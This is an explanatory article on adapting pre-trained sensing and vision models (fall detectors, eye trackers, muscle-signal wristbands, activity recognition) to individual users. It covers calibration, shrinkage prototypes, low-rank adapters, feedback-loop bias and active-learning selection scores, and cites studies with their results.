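# Adapting a pre-trained vision or sensing model to one user: active learning, self-labelling and feedback loops

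## What does it mean to adapt a model to one user?

Adapting a model to one user, or personalisation, means using that person's data to change a pre-trained model or add a correction to its output. A pre-trained model is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, its makers set by training it on data from many people or places. It takes in an image or a stretch of sensor readings and puts out an estimate, such as "fall" or "looking at the top left corner". Cameras, smartwatches, eye trackers and wristbands that read muscle signals usually come with a model that the manufacturer has already trained. Researchers often call this the population model when they compare it with a version fitted to one person.

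Face ID, the face recognition on iPhones, is a familiar example of a system that adapts to one user. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Apple developed its neural networks with over a billion images. At setup, the phone stores a mathematical representation of the owner's face, and it later adds to that representation so that a new beard or heavier make-up does not lock the owner out. Only the stored representation changes with use, whereas many of the systems discussed below alter the model itself.

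### Why the same model works better for some people than for others

Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. In *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition*, Ul Haq, Brusey and colleagues (2026) tested software that recognises 16 construction activities, such as painting and climbing, from motion sensors on the back, hip and hand. They trained it on twelve volunteers and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until every volunteer had been the one left out. Mean accuracy was 77.5%, but it ranged from 61.9% to 88.7% between volunteers (random guessing would give 6.25%). Earlier studies of the same recordings had reported up to about 99%, but rarely from a test that kept the volunteer's own data entirely out of training. A model sold in a device has not been trained on the buyer's data, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

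Users differ partly in their bodies. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband from Meta that turns the electrical activity of muscles into computer commands. The signals for one gesture varied so much between people, and between wearings of the band, that they were often no more alike than the signals for two different gestures. The researchers attribute this to sensor placement, anatomy, physiology and behaviour. When they trained separate models on 100 individuals, the model trained on a person's own data beat the other 99 for 98% of people. They found no clusters of similar people, which rules out shipping a few versions for different body types.

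Meta collected data from far more people, up to 6,627 depending on the task, and the resulting models worked for new users without calibration. But error fell with the number of people along a power law, so each doubling removed less error than the one before. Personalisation still improved the handwriting model by 16%.

A user's age and habits also matter. In *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) trained a fall detector on 16 students aged 23 to 33, who deliberately fell onto an air mattress. Four people over 60 then wore it at home for three hours a day, and it gave each of them an average of 15 to 21 false alarms a day. At the wrist, hand washing produces a peak in acceleration about as high as a fall does. Walking down stairs and lifting heavy objects, which were missing from the training recordings, also set off the detector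 in a separate home trial with students. The review *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* found that researchers had validated most wearable detectors on healthy volunteers who simulated their falls.

The sensor's position also matters. In the construction study, a single sensor in the trouser pocket gave a mean accuracy of 53.1%, against 67.9% for one on the back. Cameras can be even more sensitive to position. In the simulated robot tests of *M-WAM* (2026), raising the camera by 5 cm cut the success rates of rival robot-control models by 39 to 57 percentage points, while dimming the images to 30% of their brightness cut them by 7 to 12. The paper's own model lost less than 7 points in both tests, so some of this sensitivity comes from the model's design. Lighting can do more harm elsewhere. In *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the performance of CLIP,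 a widely used pre-trained image model, degraded significantly across lighting conditions.

Places differ, as people do. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran one pre-trained model, which can distinguish more than 800,000 species, on images from 546 fixed wildlife cameras. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 sites and was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

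### What fine-tuning does

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "fall" or "not a fall". Training compares the model's output with the label, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues this process from the pre-trained parameters, using a small set of new examples. The model has already learned what people have in common, so the new examples only need to cover how this user differs.

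Developers often let only part of the model change. *StickFigure* (2026) describes a camera that adapts to its site from one picture of the empty scene. The software pastes labelled images of other people onto that background and trains only the last stages of the network on the result. It also mixes in some of the original training examples, a practice known as replay, so that the network keeps its earlier ability. After this training, the software freezes the model.

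A lighter option leaves the network unchanged and fits a correction on top. To calibrate the virtual-reality eye tracker in *GazeShift* (2026), the user looks at a few marked points. The network computes a list of numbers z from each eye image, and the system estimates the gaze direction as g = Wz + b, so calibration only has to find W and b.

Adapting a model to one user can improve its accuracy substantially. Ul Haq and colleagues added 30% of each person's own recordings to the training data for their four weakest performers, and mean accuracy for those four rose from 68.4% to 85.2%. Judging by the size of the data set, the added recordings came to roughly five minutes of labelled movement per person. Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy, even with correct labels. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the wildlife model in the simplest way on everything a site had recorded so far, and tested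 it on the following period, average accuracy over 20 sites fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. The training images were few and dominated by common species, and the animals and backgrounds had changed by the time of the test.

### Where the labels come from

During development, people can be paid to label data. After the device ships, labels have to come from somewhere else.

One source of labels is a calibration session, a short period in which the user does known things, such as looking at marked points. These labels are about as reliable as labels get, because the system set the task. But calibration takes the user's time and often has to be repeated. *GazeShift* includes a new calibration before each recording because the headset slips, and *EyeTheia* (2026), an eye-tracking toolbox, fine-tunes its model on a few samples at the start of every session. All five participants who tried the glasses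 in *GazeAgent* (2026) preferred a mode without deliberate calibration for routine use. They found explicit calibration predictable but disruptive.

The user can also answer questions in daily life. Each request for a label is called a query. Because people tire of queries, a system may use active learning, in which the model chooses which examples a person should label, for instance those on which its output is least certain. Not every question to the user counts as active learning. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized Fall Detection by Balancing Data with Selective Feedback Using Contrastive Learning* that a fall detector has little choice about what to ask, because it cannot control when alerts occur and the wearer can only confirm or reject them.

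Labels take the least human effort when a machine produces them. A pseudo-label is a machine-produced label that training treats as correct. If the model classifies a four-second stretch of movement as "not a fall" with high confidence, the system can give the stretch that label and train on it. Training a model on labels derived from its own predictions is called self-training. Test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on the data it meets in use, often relies on self-training. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that the gains depend on reliable initial labels and that self-training can reinforce wrong predictions.

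Face ID combines the last two sources. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new representation of the face for a limited number of further matches, in effect using its own prediction as the label. After a near miss, it adds the new face only if the user enters the passcode straight away. The passcode is a much better label, though it shows only that someone knows the code, not whose face is in front of the camera.

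### The cycle in a smartwatch fall detector

The detectors that Yasmin and colleagues built in 2025 and 2026 show how such labels flow back into a model. The cycle has five steps:

1. The watch collects 128 readings of wrist acceleration, about four seconds' worth, and the model turns them into a probability that the wearer has fallen.
2. If the probability is high enough, the watch raises an alert and displays "Did you fall?" The 2025 version averages ten consecutive probabilities and alerts when the average exceeds 0.5, so that one stray reading does not set it off.
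3. The wearer taps YES or NO. The app stores the readings with the reply as their label, a real fall or a false alarm.
4. A computer adds the stored replies to the original training data and trains a new version of the model.
5. The new version goes onto the watch and starts predicting.

Commercial products share the first steps. When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it displays an alert and logs the fall unless the wearer replies that they did not fall. Apple warns that the watch cannot detect all falls and that high-impact activity may trigger an alert.

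Step 4 determines whether the cycle personalises anything. In the 2026 study, the researchers trained a separate model for each wearer. In 2025, they had pooled replies from ten students to train one new model for everybody. Four other people over 60, who had contributed none of the replies, got two to four false alarms a day when they wore that version. The improvement, if it holds up beyond groups of four, therefore came from a better population model, though such a gain is easily mistaken for a benefit of personalisation.

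The cycle is a feedback loop, meaning that a model's outputs shape the data or labels it next trains on. This can distort learning in two ways. Some labels may be wrong, because the model produced them itself or the wearer tapped the wrong button. Or the labels may all be right but the data unbalanced, because the watch collects replies only about moments when the model raised an alert. In an ordinary week nearly all of those replies will be NO, and a missed fall adds nothing to the data unless the wearer reports it, which the 2025 app allows with a "FELL" button. In the 2026 study, this selection alone made a detector worse even though the answers were correct.

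### Recall and precision

Saying that a model performs worse requires a measure, and plain accuracy is a bad one for rare events. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 time windows, 10 of which contain a fall. It catches 8 of the falls and raises 40 false alarms.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | 8 | 2 |
| No fall | 40 | 950 |

Recall is the share of real events that the detector catches, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, here 8 of 48, or about 0.17. Its accuracy of 95.8% is misleading, because a watch that never raised an alert would score 99%. Researchers often combine recall and precision into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 0.28.

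Precision and recall usually trade off against each other. A higher alert threshold removes false alarms but also misses some real falls, so a rise in precision alone doesn't prove that a fall detector has improved.

Real falls are much rarer than one window in a hundred. The review *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a home study by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues that recorded 270 seconds of falls in more than 2,000,000 seconds of data, roughly one second in 7,400. If falls were that rare in the example above, and recall and the rate of false alarms per ordinary window stayed the same, only about one alert in 375 would be a real fall, which is why the wearer's replies are so one-sided.

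### Shift and drift

A model can get worse over time through shift or drift. Shift is a change in the incoming data, such as new lighting, a sensor that has moved, or a different wearer. For example, a fall-detection watch may give more false alarms after the wearer moves it to the other wrist. Drift is the model's gradual move away from correct behaviour through its own updates. For example, after six rounds of retraining, the watch may miss falls it used to catch, even though nothing about the wearer has changed.

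A frozen model cannot drift, but it can handle shift only as well as its original training allows. Updating the model is the usual remedy for shift, but it also makes drift possible. One way to tell drift from shift is to keep a copy of the original model and run both models on the same recent, correctly labelled data. If the original does better, the updates have made the model worse. If both do badly, the data has probably shifted. This test requires correct labels, and deployed systems seldom have many.

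The terms are less settled than the distinction, and sources use different names for cases of shift. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, uses "data drift" for a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives, according to Mondaq's *FDA publishes digital health and artificial intelligence glossary*. *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses "concept drift" for the arrival of a new user, and the 2025 fall-detection study uses "model drift" for the loss of performance when a model moves to a different device.

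## How does a model learn from a few of a user's labels, and how much does it gain?

A calibration session yields seconds or minutes of labelled data, while the network may have millions of parameters. Adaptation methods differ mainly in how many of those parameters the user's data can change. The network can be divided into an encoder and a last layer. The encoder, which holds nearly all the parameters, turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar inputs get similar embeddings. The last layer turns the embedding into a score for each class. A developer can leave both parts unchanged and correct the final answer, replace the last layer with average embeddings of the user's examples, retrain the last layer or a small added module, or retrain everything.

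### Correcting the output

In gaze tracking, a small correction for each user can improve accuracy a lot. A model can estimate the optical axis, the direction in which the eyeball points, from a camera image of the pupil. But people look along a slightly different line, the visual axis, because the part of the retina with the sharpest vision sits off-centre. The angle between the two, called the kappa angle, varies from person to person, and *GazeShift* gives it as the reason for calibrating each user. A model trained on thousands of other people's eyes will therefore have a fairly constant error on a new user, and a few looks at known points are enough to measure it.

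The simplest correction subtracts the offset between the estimated gaze and the true target. In *Head, Gaze, or Finger?* (2026), a study of augmented-reality controls for people with low vision, participants looked at targets in several directions while the software measured the angle between each target and the estimated gaze. One version of the correction averaged the offsets from all the targets, while the other used only the four targets nearest to the current estimate, because the error can change across the field of view. If the estimates land 2° too far right on the left side of the view and 1° too far right on the right side, a single average correction of 1.5° leaves an error of 0.5° on both sides, which the local version removes.

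A slightly more complex correction can also stretch and skew the estimate. *GazeAgent*, for example, fits six coefficients for each user. All such corrections need few labels because they have few parameters. They work when the model's error is systematic and its output is a quantity such as an angle. If the encoder gives two gestures nearly the same embedding, adjusting the output won't separate them.

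### Averaging the user's own examples

A prototype is the average embedding of one class. To build prototypes for a user, the device runs the frozen encoder on each labelled example and averages the embeddings for each class, such as "walking" or "climbing stairs". It then assigns each new input to the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's embedding.

Plain averages have two weaknesses. With a single example, the prototype is that example, however odd it was. And a class that the user never demonstrated has no prototype, so the device can't predict it. Both problems go away if the prototype starts at the population's average and moves towards the user's as examples come in:

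prototype = (k × population average + n × user's average) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of examples from the user, and k is how many examples the population average counts as. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the user's average towards the population's.

Suppose one number in the embedding of "climbing stairs" averages 2 in the population and 5 for this user, and k is 4. After one example the prototype is (4 × 2 + 1 × 5) / 5 = 2.6. After four examples it is 3.5, and after sixteen it is 4.4. If the user stumbled during the only example and it came out as 9, a plain average would put the prototype at 9, while the formula gives 3.4. A large k protects against stumbles but slows adaptation for someone who really does climb stairs differently.

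Burzer, Beigl and Riedel (2026), in *BayaHAR*, a method for recognising activities from worn motion sensors, let the data set k. They treat the population average as a prior belief about the user's average and update it by Bayes' rule, assuming that embeddings follow a bell curve. Their result is the formula above with

k = variance of the user's examples / variance of the population's examples

They compute k separately for each activity and for each number in the embedding. If a user's examples vary half as much as the population's, k is 0.5, and after four examples the population average keeps a weight of 0.5 / 4.5, or 11%. If the user's examples vary twice as much, k is 2 and the weight is 33%. Variance can't be estimated from one example, so they set k to 1 when there is only one, which puts the prototype halfway between the population average and the example.

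The prior's variance should reflect how much people's averages differ from one another, but it is taken from the spread of all training examples, which also includes the variation within each person. This makes the prior looser than strict Bayesian reasoning would, so the user's examples count for more.

The researchers tested the method on four public collections of motion recordings. They left each person out of training in turn, took one three-second example of each activity from that person, and tested on the rest of that person's data, averaging over 100 random choices of examples. The table gives the gain over the unadapted model in percentage points of macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over activities so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The last column gives results for a new last layer that the researchers fitted to the user's examples alone.

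| Data set | People | BayaHAR | Plain prototypes | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARTH | 22 | +33.44 | +30.73 | +30.88 |
| HAPT | 30 | +23.42 | +22.63 | +22.74 |
| WEAR | 24 | +8.12 | +5.37 | +5.26 |
| HHAR | 9 | +2.76 | −2.65 | −3.27 |

Shrinkage contributed little to most of the large gains. On HARTH, any method that used three seconds of the person's data gained about 30 points, and shrinkage added less than 3. Shrinkage mattered most on HHAR, where a single example made the plain methods worse than no adaptation. With 16 examples (48 seconds) per activity, the plain methods had largely caught up, and the new last layer was the best method on three of the four data sets. BayaHAR gained between 6.8 and 33.7 points at that stage, so on HARTH almost all of the gain came from the first three seconds of data.

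Burzer and colleagues also tried a calibration in which the user says which activities they did but not when. The software estimates how likely each three-second stretch is to belong to each of the named activities, then computes weighted averages. With one stretch per activity, this gained 0.56 to 32.13 points. In both versions, the calibration examples and the test data were drawn at random from the same person's recordings, so the figures don't measure how well a calibration works a week later.

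### Retraining the last layer or adding a small module

Retraining the last layer takes very little computation. *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* describes doing this on a microcontroller, the kind of small low-power chip that wearables use. The chip uses each labelled example once to adjust the layer and doesn't need to store the example. Each update took less than 0.2 milliseconds and used about 4 microjoules, compared with 35 microjoules for one ordinary prediction.

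Mean accuracy rose from 90.4% to 94.0% on 12 gym exercises, from 91.9% to 95.7% on hand gestures sensed by ultrasound, and from 67.1% to 84.0% on hand gestures sensed by motion and electric charge. The last task also had the largest drop in accuracy for new users. Its accuracy was 26 points lower when training excluded the person entirely than when it included other sessions by the same person. For the gym exercises the difference was under one point.

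The researchers call this few-shot learning, but each person supplied 40% of their recordings. For the ultrasound gestures, that is about 40 labelled repetitions of each gesture if everyone contributed equally, which is more than most watch buyers would be willing to record.

Bradshaw, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer labels in *TransfHAR*. They pre-trained an encoder on public recordings of coarse wrist movement, such as walking and exercise, without using their labels. Ten people then each chose seven activities of their own, such as stirring coffee or typing, and recorded each with a watch for one minute on three occasions, taking it off in between. The watch trained a final layer on one recording of each activity in under a second, and the researchers tested it on the other two. Random guessing would score 14%.

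| Labelled data per activity | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 seconds | 75.2% | 15.6 points |
| 12.8 seconds | 86.7% | 8.5 points |
| 1 minute | 90.4% | 4.8 points |

The extra examples raise the average and narrow the differences between people. Results from the short conditions somewhat overstate how well the method works, though, because the researchers picked the examples at random from the whole minute. Someone who records 13 seconds in one go will supply less varied movement.

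A developer can insert a small trainable module inside a frozen encoder instead of replacing the last layer. One popular design is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and LoRA changes this matrix to W + PQᵀ, where P and Q are narrow matrices. If W is 512 × 512, it has 262,144 weights, while P and Q with eight columns each have 8,192 in total. P starts at zero, so the module doesn't affect the layer's output until training begins.

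Tao and Chen (2026), in *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?*, fitted such modules for 235 people. Each person imagined moving the left or right hand, and the model predicted which hand from brain signals recorded by scalp electrodes. With 22 to 120 labelled attempts per person, personal modules beat the population model on average in all nine combinations of three models and three data sets, by 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

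Tao and Chen checked whether this gain was personal by giving people modules fitted to strangers, which did worse than a person's own by 2.4 to 7.3 points. In one combination the strangers' modules still slightly beat the population model, so part of the gain there came from something that people share. Tao and Chen also trained the population models for four times as long, in case the personal modules were only making up for too little training, and the personal gain stayed positive. The longer training used the same people, so it doesn't show the effect of training on more people.

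Fifty-four people had recordings from two days. Modules from the first day still improved two of the three models on the second day, by 1.3 and 1.6 points, or 61% and 83% of the gain from a fresh calibration that day. The third model, CBraMod, gained 0.04 points. Its first-day modules still beat other users' modules by 2.9 points, but only because those made the model worse. A comparison with other users' modules alone would have made a module that barely helped look useful. Updating the first-day module with 5 to 20 new labels mostly gained less than a full recalibration.

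Some modules need no training on the device. *REACT* (2026) describes a wristband system that estimates hand pose from muscle signals. A small network turns under 45 seconds of calibration recordings into a compact description of the user, which sets how much to scale and shift the frozen encoder's internal values. This cut the angular error by up to 3.9%, a modest gain, though on a hard task. The gain was close to zero in *HB-PVI* (2026), where added modules raised mean F1 by 0.001 to 0.002 for 47 people.

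### Retraining everything

These methods are hard to compare across separate studies because the sensors, people and amounts of data differ. Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget*, removed most of those differences. They used forearm muscle recordings from 77 people in three public databases, with 41 to 52 hand gestures to tell apart. For each person, they trained an encoder on everyone else in the same database, then adapted copies of it with the same few repetitions of each gesture. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

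| Database | Repetitions of each gesture | No adaptation | Prototypes | Last layer | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB1, 27 people | 1 | 0.103 | 0.428 | 0.169 | 0.523 |
| | 5 | 0.103 | 0.734 | 0.651 | 0.911 |
| DB2, 40 people | 1 | 0.198 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.796 |
| | 4 | 0.198 | 0.733 | 0.772 | 0.981 |
| DB5, 10 people | 1 | 0.154 | 0.261 | 0.194 | 0.325 |
| | 4 | 0.154 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.642 |

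Retraining the whole network did best at every label budget. It beat prototypes for all 27 people in DB1, all 40 in DB2, and nine or ten of the ten in DB5. Odeyemi and Zhang also tried changing the encoder ten times more slowly than the last layer, but this did worse than plain retraining every time. So retraining on a handful of labels did not ruin the large network here, despite the common worry that it would, at least for gestures that the user had demonstrated.

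Retraining only the last layer did worst with one repetition of each gesture. The encoder's embeddings have 256 numbers, so with 52 gestures plus rest, the layer has more than 13,000 weights to fit from very little data. Prototypes have no weights to fit, and they recovered 52 to 78% of the gain from full fine-tuning. They need only one pass through the network for each labelled window of signal and no separate copy of the model for each user, so they may be the better choice for a wristband that has to recalibrate every time someone puts it on.

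The ranking was reversed in *TransfHAR*, where a frozen encoder with a new last layer beat a fully fine-tuned one by 2 to 4 points on all three public test sets. Both results can be right. The encoder in *TransfHAR* had learned from a broad collection of wrist movements, and the fine-tuning used many people's data for a new set of activities. The muscle-signal encoder was trained on only a few dozen forearms and was nearly useless on a new one without adaptation. A new last layer is nearly enough when the encoder already separates a user's gestures, but otherwise the encoder itself has to change.

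A pre-trained model can also do worse than a simple classifier trained only on one person's recordings. On DB5, full fine-tuning reached 0.642 at best, while such a classifier, using hand-designed features, scored 0.802.

### Twenty minutes of handwriting

The muscle-signal databases are small, so population models trained on them are weak. Meta had collected handwriting data from thousands of people, so Kaifosh and Reardon could study what personalisation adds to a strong population model. Users of Meta's wristband write in the air or on a surface without a pen, and the model turns their muscle signals into text. Errors are measured by the character error rate, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the model's text, divided by the length of the correct text.

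The researchers adapted the population model to 40 people whose data they had not used to train it. For each person, they set aside three recording sessions for testing, one for each posture: writing on a surface while seated, on the leg while seated, and on the leg while standing. They then fine-tuned every parameter of the model on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 minutes of the person's other recordings. They repeated this with population models trained on different numbers of people, from 25 to 6,527.

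On average, personalisation lowered the error for every amount of personal data and every population size, and more personal data always lowered it further. The 16% reduction in median error mentioned earlier took only 20 minutes of data from the user, with a model already trained on data from about 6,400 people. According to the curve fitted to the population models, recruiting another 6,400 people would have given roughly the same improvement.

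The gain from a user's labels shrinks, in absolute terms and as a percentage, as the model is trained on more people, but extra data from other people also becomes less useful. For the model trained on 25 people, 20 minutes of data from the user helped as much as 14,000 extra minutes from other people, which is about seven times the original training set. For the model trained on 200 people, 14,000 extra minutes from other people helped only as much as about one minute from the user.

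The gain from personalisation varies between people. With the largest population model, personalisation helped 88% of the 40 people, and the median individual improvement was 8.35%. That is about half of the 16% above, which compares the group's median error before and after, and it's closer to what a single user should expect. People with high error rates under the population model gained most, while some whose error was already low got worse. Stopping training early largely prevented those losses, but choosing when to stop requires extra labelled data. The researchers used the test data for this, so their results overstate how well early stopping would work in a product.

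They also tested each person's model on the other people. It beat the population model for only 7% of the pairs, and on average it increased the error by about 9%. A wristband that two people share should therefore usually have a personalised model for each of them or use the population model for both. All these results come from recorded handwriting, not from people writing live with a personalised model, so they leave out any benefit from users adjusting to it.

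### Variety in the calibration data

The handwriting test covered three postures, and the personal training data came from many sessions. A quick calibration rarely includes that much variety. In *Pose-Robust Calibration Strategy for Point-of-Gaze Estimation on Mobile Phones*, Zhao, Zeng and Shan (2025) measured how limited variety affects gaze estimation. They filmed 32 students looking at marked points on a phone screen while holding the phone in 12 combinations of position and orientation. They trained two gaze networks on 27 of the students and calibrated them for the other five, varying the numbers of points and head poses.

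The table shows the more accurate network's average error across all poses, in centimetres, after full fine-tuning. Without calibration, its error was 2.54 cm.

| Head poses in calibration | 1 point | 5 points | 9 points | 13 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.36 | 2.38 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 2.23 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 2.04 | 2.03 | 2.00 |

In the top row, thirteen points are hardly better than one. In every column, the error falls with nearly every added pose. One point seen from four poses gave a lower error than thirteen points seen from one pose.

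Calibration in a single pose can work well in that pose but fail in others. With nine points, the error fell by 44% to 1.42 cm when the pose stayed the same, but by only 6% across all poses. Methods that fitted a new output stage from scratch did much worse. A linear layer calibrated in one pose had an average error of at least 3.19 cm, which was worse than no calibration.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people keep looking at each point while moving and tilting the phone. In a second set of recordings, calibrating on six points with a moving phone reduced the error to 1.10 cm, compared with 1.52 cm for a still phone and 1.75 cm without calibration. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the moving phone. The researchers simulated both procedures from the same videos and picked the moving phone's calibration frames at regular intervals throughout, so many test frames nearly matched frames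 the model had just trained on. The group was also small, with five people. But the main finding held for both networks and most of the calibration methods, and it fits the brain-signal result, where a module fitted on one day lost some or all of its value by the next.

### Who needs personalisation

Users whom the population model serves badly have the most to gain. In both the wristband study and the microcontroller study, users with low starting accuracy tended to improve most. *STELLA* (Sivaroopan, Zomaya and Thilakarathna, 2026) feeds motion-sensor data to a frozen language model. It adapts to a user by retraining only the sensor-reading part, about 10% of the parameters, and by giving the language model some of the user's labelled examples with each new input. F1 rose from 70.79% to 92.70% on one data set and from 95.56% to 100% on another. But each result is for the one person whom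 the original model served worst, and used half of that person's data, so it doesn't indicate what an ordinary user would gain.

For people whom the population model already serves well, calibration takes 20 minutes of prompted handwriting, brings a minor gain and makes results worse for a few. Recruiting more people for the training data is a one-time effort for the manufacturer and helps everyone, including users who never calibrate, whereas personalisation takes time from every user. It makes sense to offer personalisation selectively, as Kaifosh and Reardon suggest, to users for whom the population model does not work well enough. The device would first have to identify these users, which it could do with a short test with known answers, without changing the model.

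People who want the device to recognise something it was never trained on also need to supply personal data, however good the population model is. Participants in the *TransfHAR* study chose their own activities, so the watch could not have recognised any of those activities without their examples.

Kaifosh and Reardon trained their models on able-bodied participants, and they say it is unclear whether the models will work for people with motor disabilities, although early work looks promising. People missing from the training data probably have more to gain from calibration than the 40 people in the test, but they may also find it harder to do. In *Head, Gaze, or Finger?*, participants who had lost their central vision could not see the calibration targets properly. Many people with this condition look with several different parts of the retina in turn, so a correction that assumes one steady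 offset does not apply to them.

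## Which examples should the user be asked to label, and when should the asking stop?

Burzer and colleagues drew their calibration examples at random, and gaze calibration follows a fixed script. In active learning, the system instead scores every unlabelled example, asks the user to label the few that score highest, retrains on the answers and repeats. Nearly all scores measure how uncertain the model's prediction is for an example, how well the example represents others, or both.

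### Scoring the candidates

The three oldest scores need only the class probabilities that the model already puts out. Write p₁ for the highest probability and p₂ for the second highest. Least confidence is 1 − p₁, the model's own estimate of the chance that its top answer is wrong. The margin is p₁ − p₂, and here the system asks about the example with the smallest value. Entropy takes in all the classes:

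H = −Σ p ln p

It is zero when the model is certain and largest when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose a model has to tell walking, climbing stairs and cycling apart, and has three unlabelled examples.

| Example | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
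| C | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Margin picks example A, where a label would settle a near tie between walking and climbing stairs. Entropy and least confidence pick example B, where the model is unsure among all the activities. With only two classes, such as "fall" and "not a fall", all three scores rank the examples identically, so it doesn't matter which one a fall detector uses.

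Disagreement needs several models, for instance copies that started training from different random parameters. The best-known version, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average:

D = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If two models both output (0.5, 0.5), D is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If one outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), their average is still (0.5, 0.5), but each model's own prediction is fairly confident, and D is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37. In the first case, both predictions are equally ambiguous, so a label would add little information. In the second, at least one model is badly wrong, and a label shows which.

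Coverage ignores the predictions and looks at the embeddings. A simple way to get it is to sort the unlabelled examples into as many clusters as there are questions to ask, and to ask about one example from each. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, use a smoother measure of how well a labelled set S covers the N unlabelled examples:

C(S) = (1/N) Σₙ max over s in S of exp(−‖zₙ − zₛ‖² / σ²)

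Here zₙ is the embedding of the nth unlabelled example. Its term is close to 1 if a labelled example lies nearby and close to 0 otherwise, and σ sets what counts as nearby. The system builds S one example at a time, always adding the one that raises C the most.

### Why ordinary examples come first

Asking about whatever confuses the model sounds obviously right, yet with few labels it often does worse than asking at random. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, offer an explanation. Imagine that a share p of the data is easy to learn and the rest is hard. After m₁ labels from the easy part and m₂ from the hard part, the error is

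error = p × E(m₁) + (1 − p) × E(α × m₂)

where E is a curve that falls as labels accumulate, and α says how much a hard label counts for compared with an easy one. Their example uses E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. If the m labels so far are a random sample, a little more labelling of the easy part cuts the error at a rate of 0.8e^(−0.8m), and the same effort on the hard part cuts it at a rate of 0.02e^(−0.02m). At m = 1 those rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so easy labels are worth 18 times as much. By m = 5 they are 0.015 and 0.018, and the hard labels have pulled ahead. The switch comes at about m = 4.7. These are units of a toy model and say nothing about how many labels a real device would need before the switch.

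A network trained on ten labels judges its own uncertainty poorly, but better uncertainty estimates don't seem to make confusing examples more useful at the start. Hacohen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on all the labels, used its reliable margins to choose ten examples per round, and trained a fresh network on those. The fresh network did worse than networks whose examples were chosen using ordinary, unreliable uncertainty scores. They suspect that choosing by a poor uncertainty estimate is much like choosing at random, which limits the damage.

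TypiClust selects typical examples to label. An example's typicality is one divided by its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the embedding space, so it is higher in crowded regions. The method clusters the data, then selects the most typical example from each of the largest clusters that have no labels yet. Without clustering, the most typical images were near copies of one another. Choosing random examples from the clusters worked less well than choosing typical ones.

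With ten labels chosen this way, and further training on the unlabelled images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 93.2%, which the paper reports as a 39.4% improvement over random choice. Part of the improvement arises because ten random draws from ten equally common classes miss 3.5 classes on average, and a model can hardly learn a class for which it has no label. Daily activities are much less evenly distributed than the classes in CIFAR-10, though. Typical windows from a wrist sensor show someone sitting at a desk, so choosing examples by typicality alone would miss falls.

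A pre-trained model that already knows the user's activities is probably past the stage at which typical examples are the best ones to label, because its predicted probabilities are informative from the first day. When a user teaches a watch their own activities, the model is still at that stage because it starts with no labelled examples of them.

### Tests on frozen features

Hacohen and colleagues trained many of their networks from scratch. Tests that freeze a strong pre-trained encoder and train only a small classifier on its embeddings are closer to what a device would do. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (Nguyen, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on photographs of 101 dishes, using DINOv2, an image encoder pre-trained without labels. All methods started with the same randomly chosen labelled photographs and added about one label per dish in each round. The table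 gives the mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Selection method | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 77.0 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Least confidence | 63.0 | 76.1 | 86.4 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| Entropy | 58.6 | 73.0 | 84.5 |
| Disagreement (BALD) | 62.2 | 73.8 | 84.3 |
| Coverage (ProbCover) | 82.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| The paper's combined method | 78.1 | 86.1 | 90.8 |

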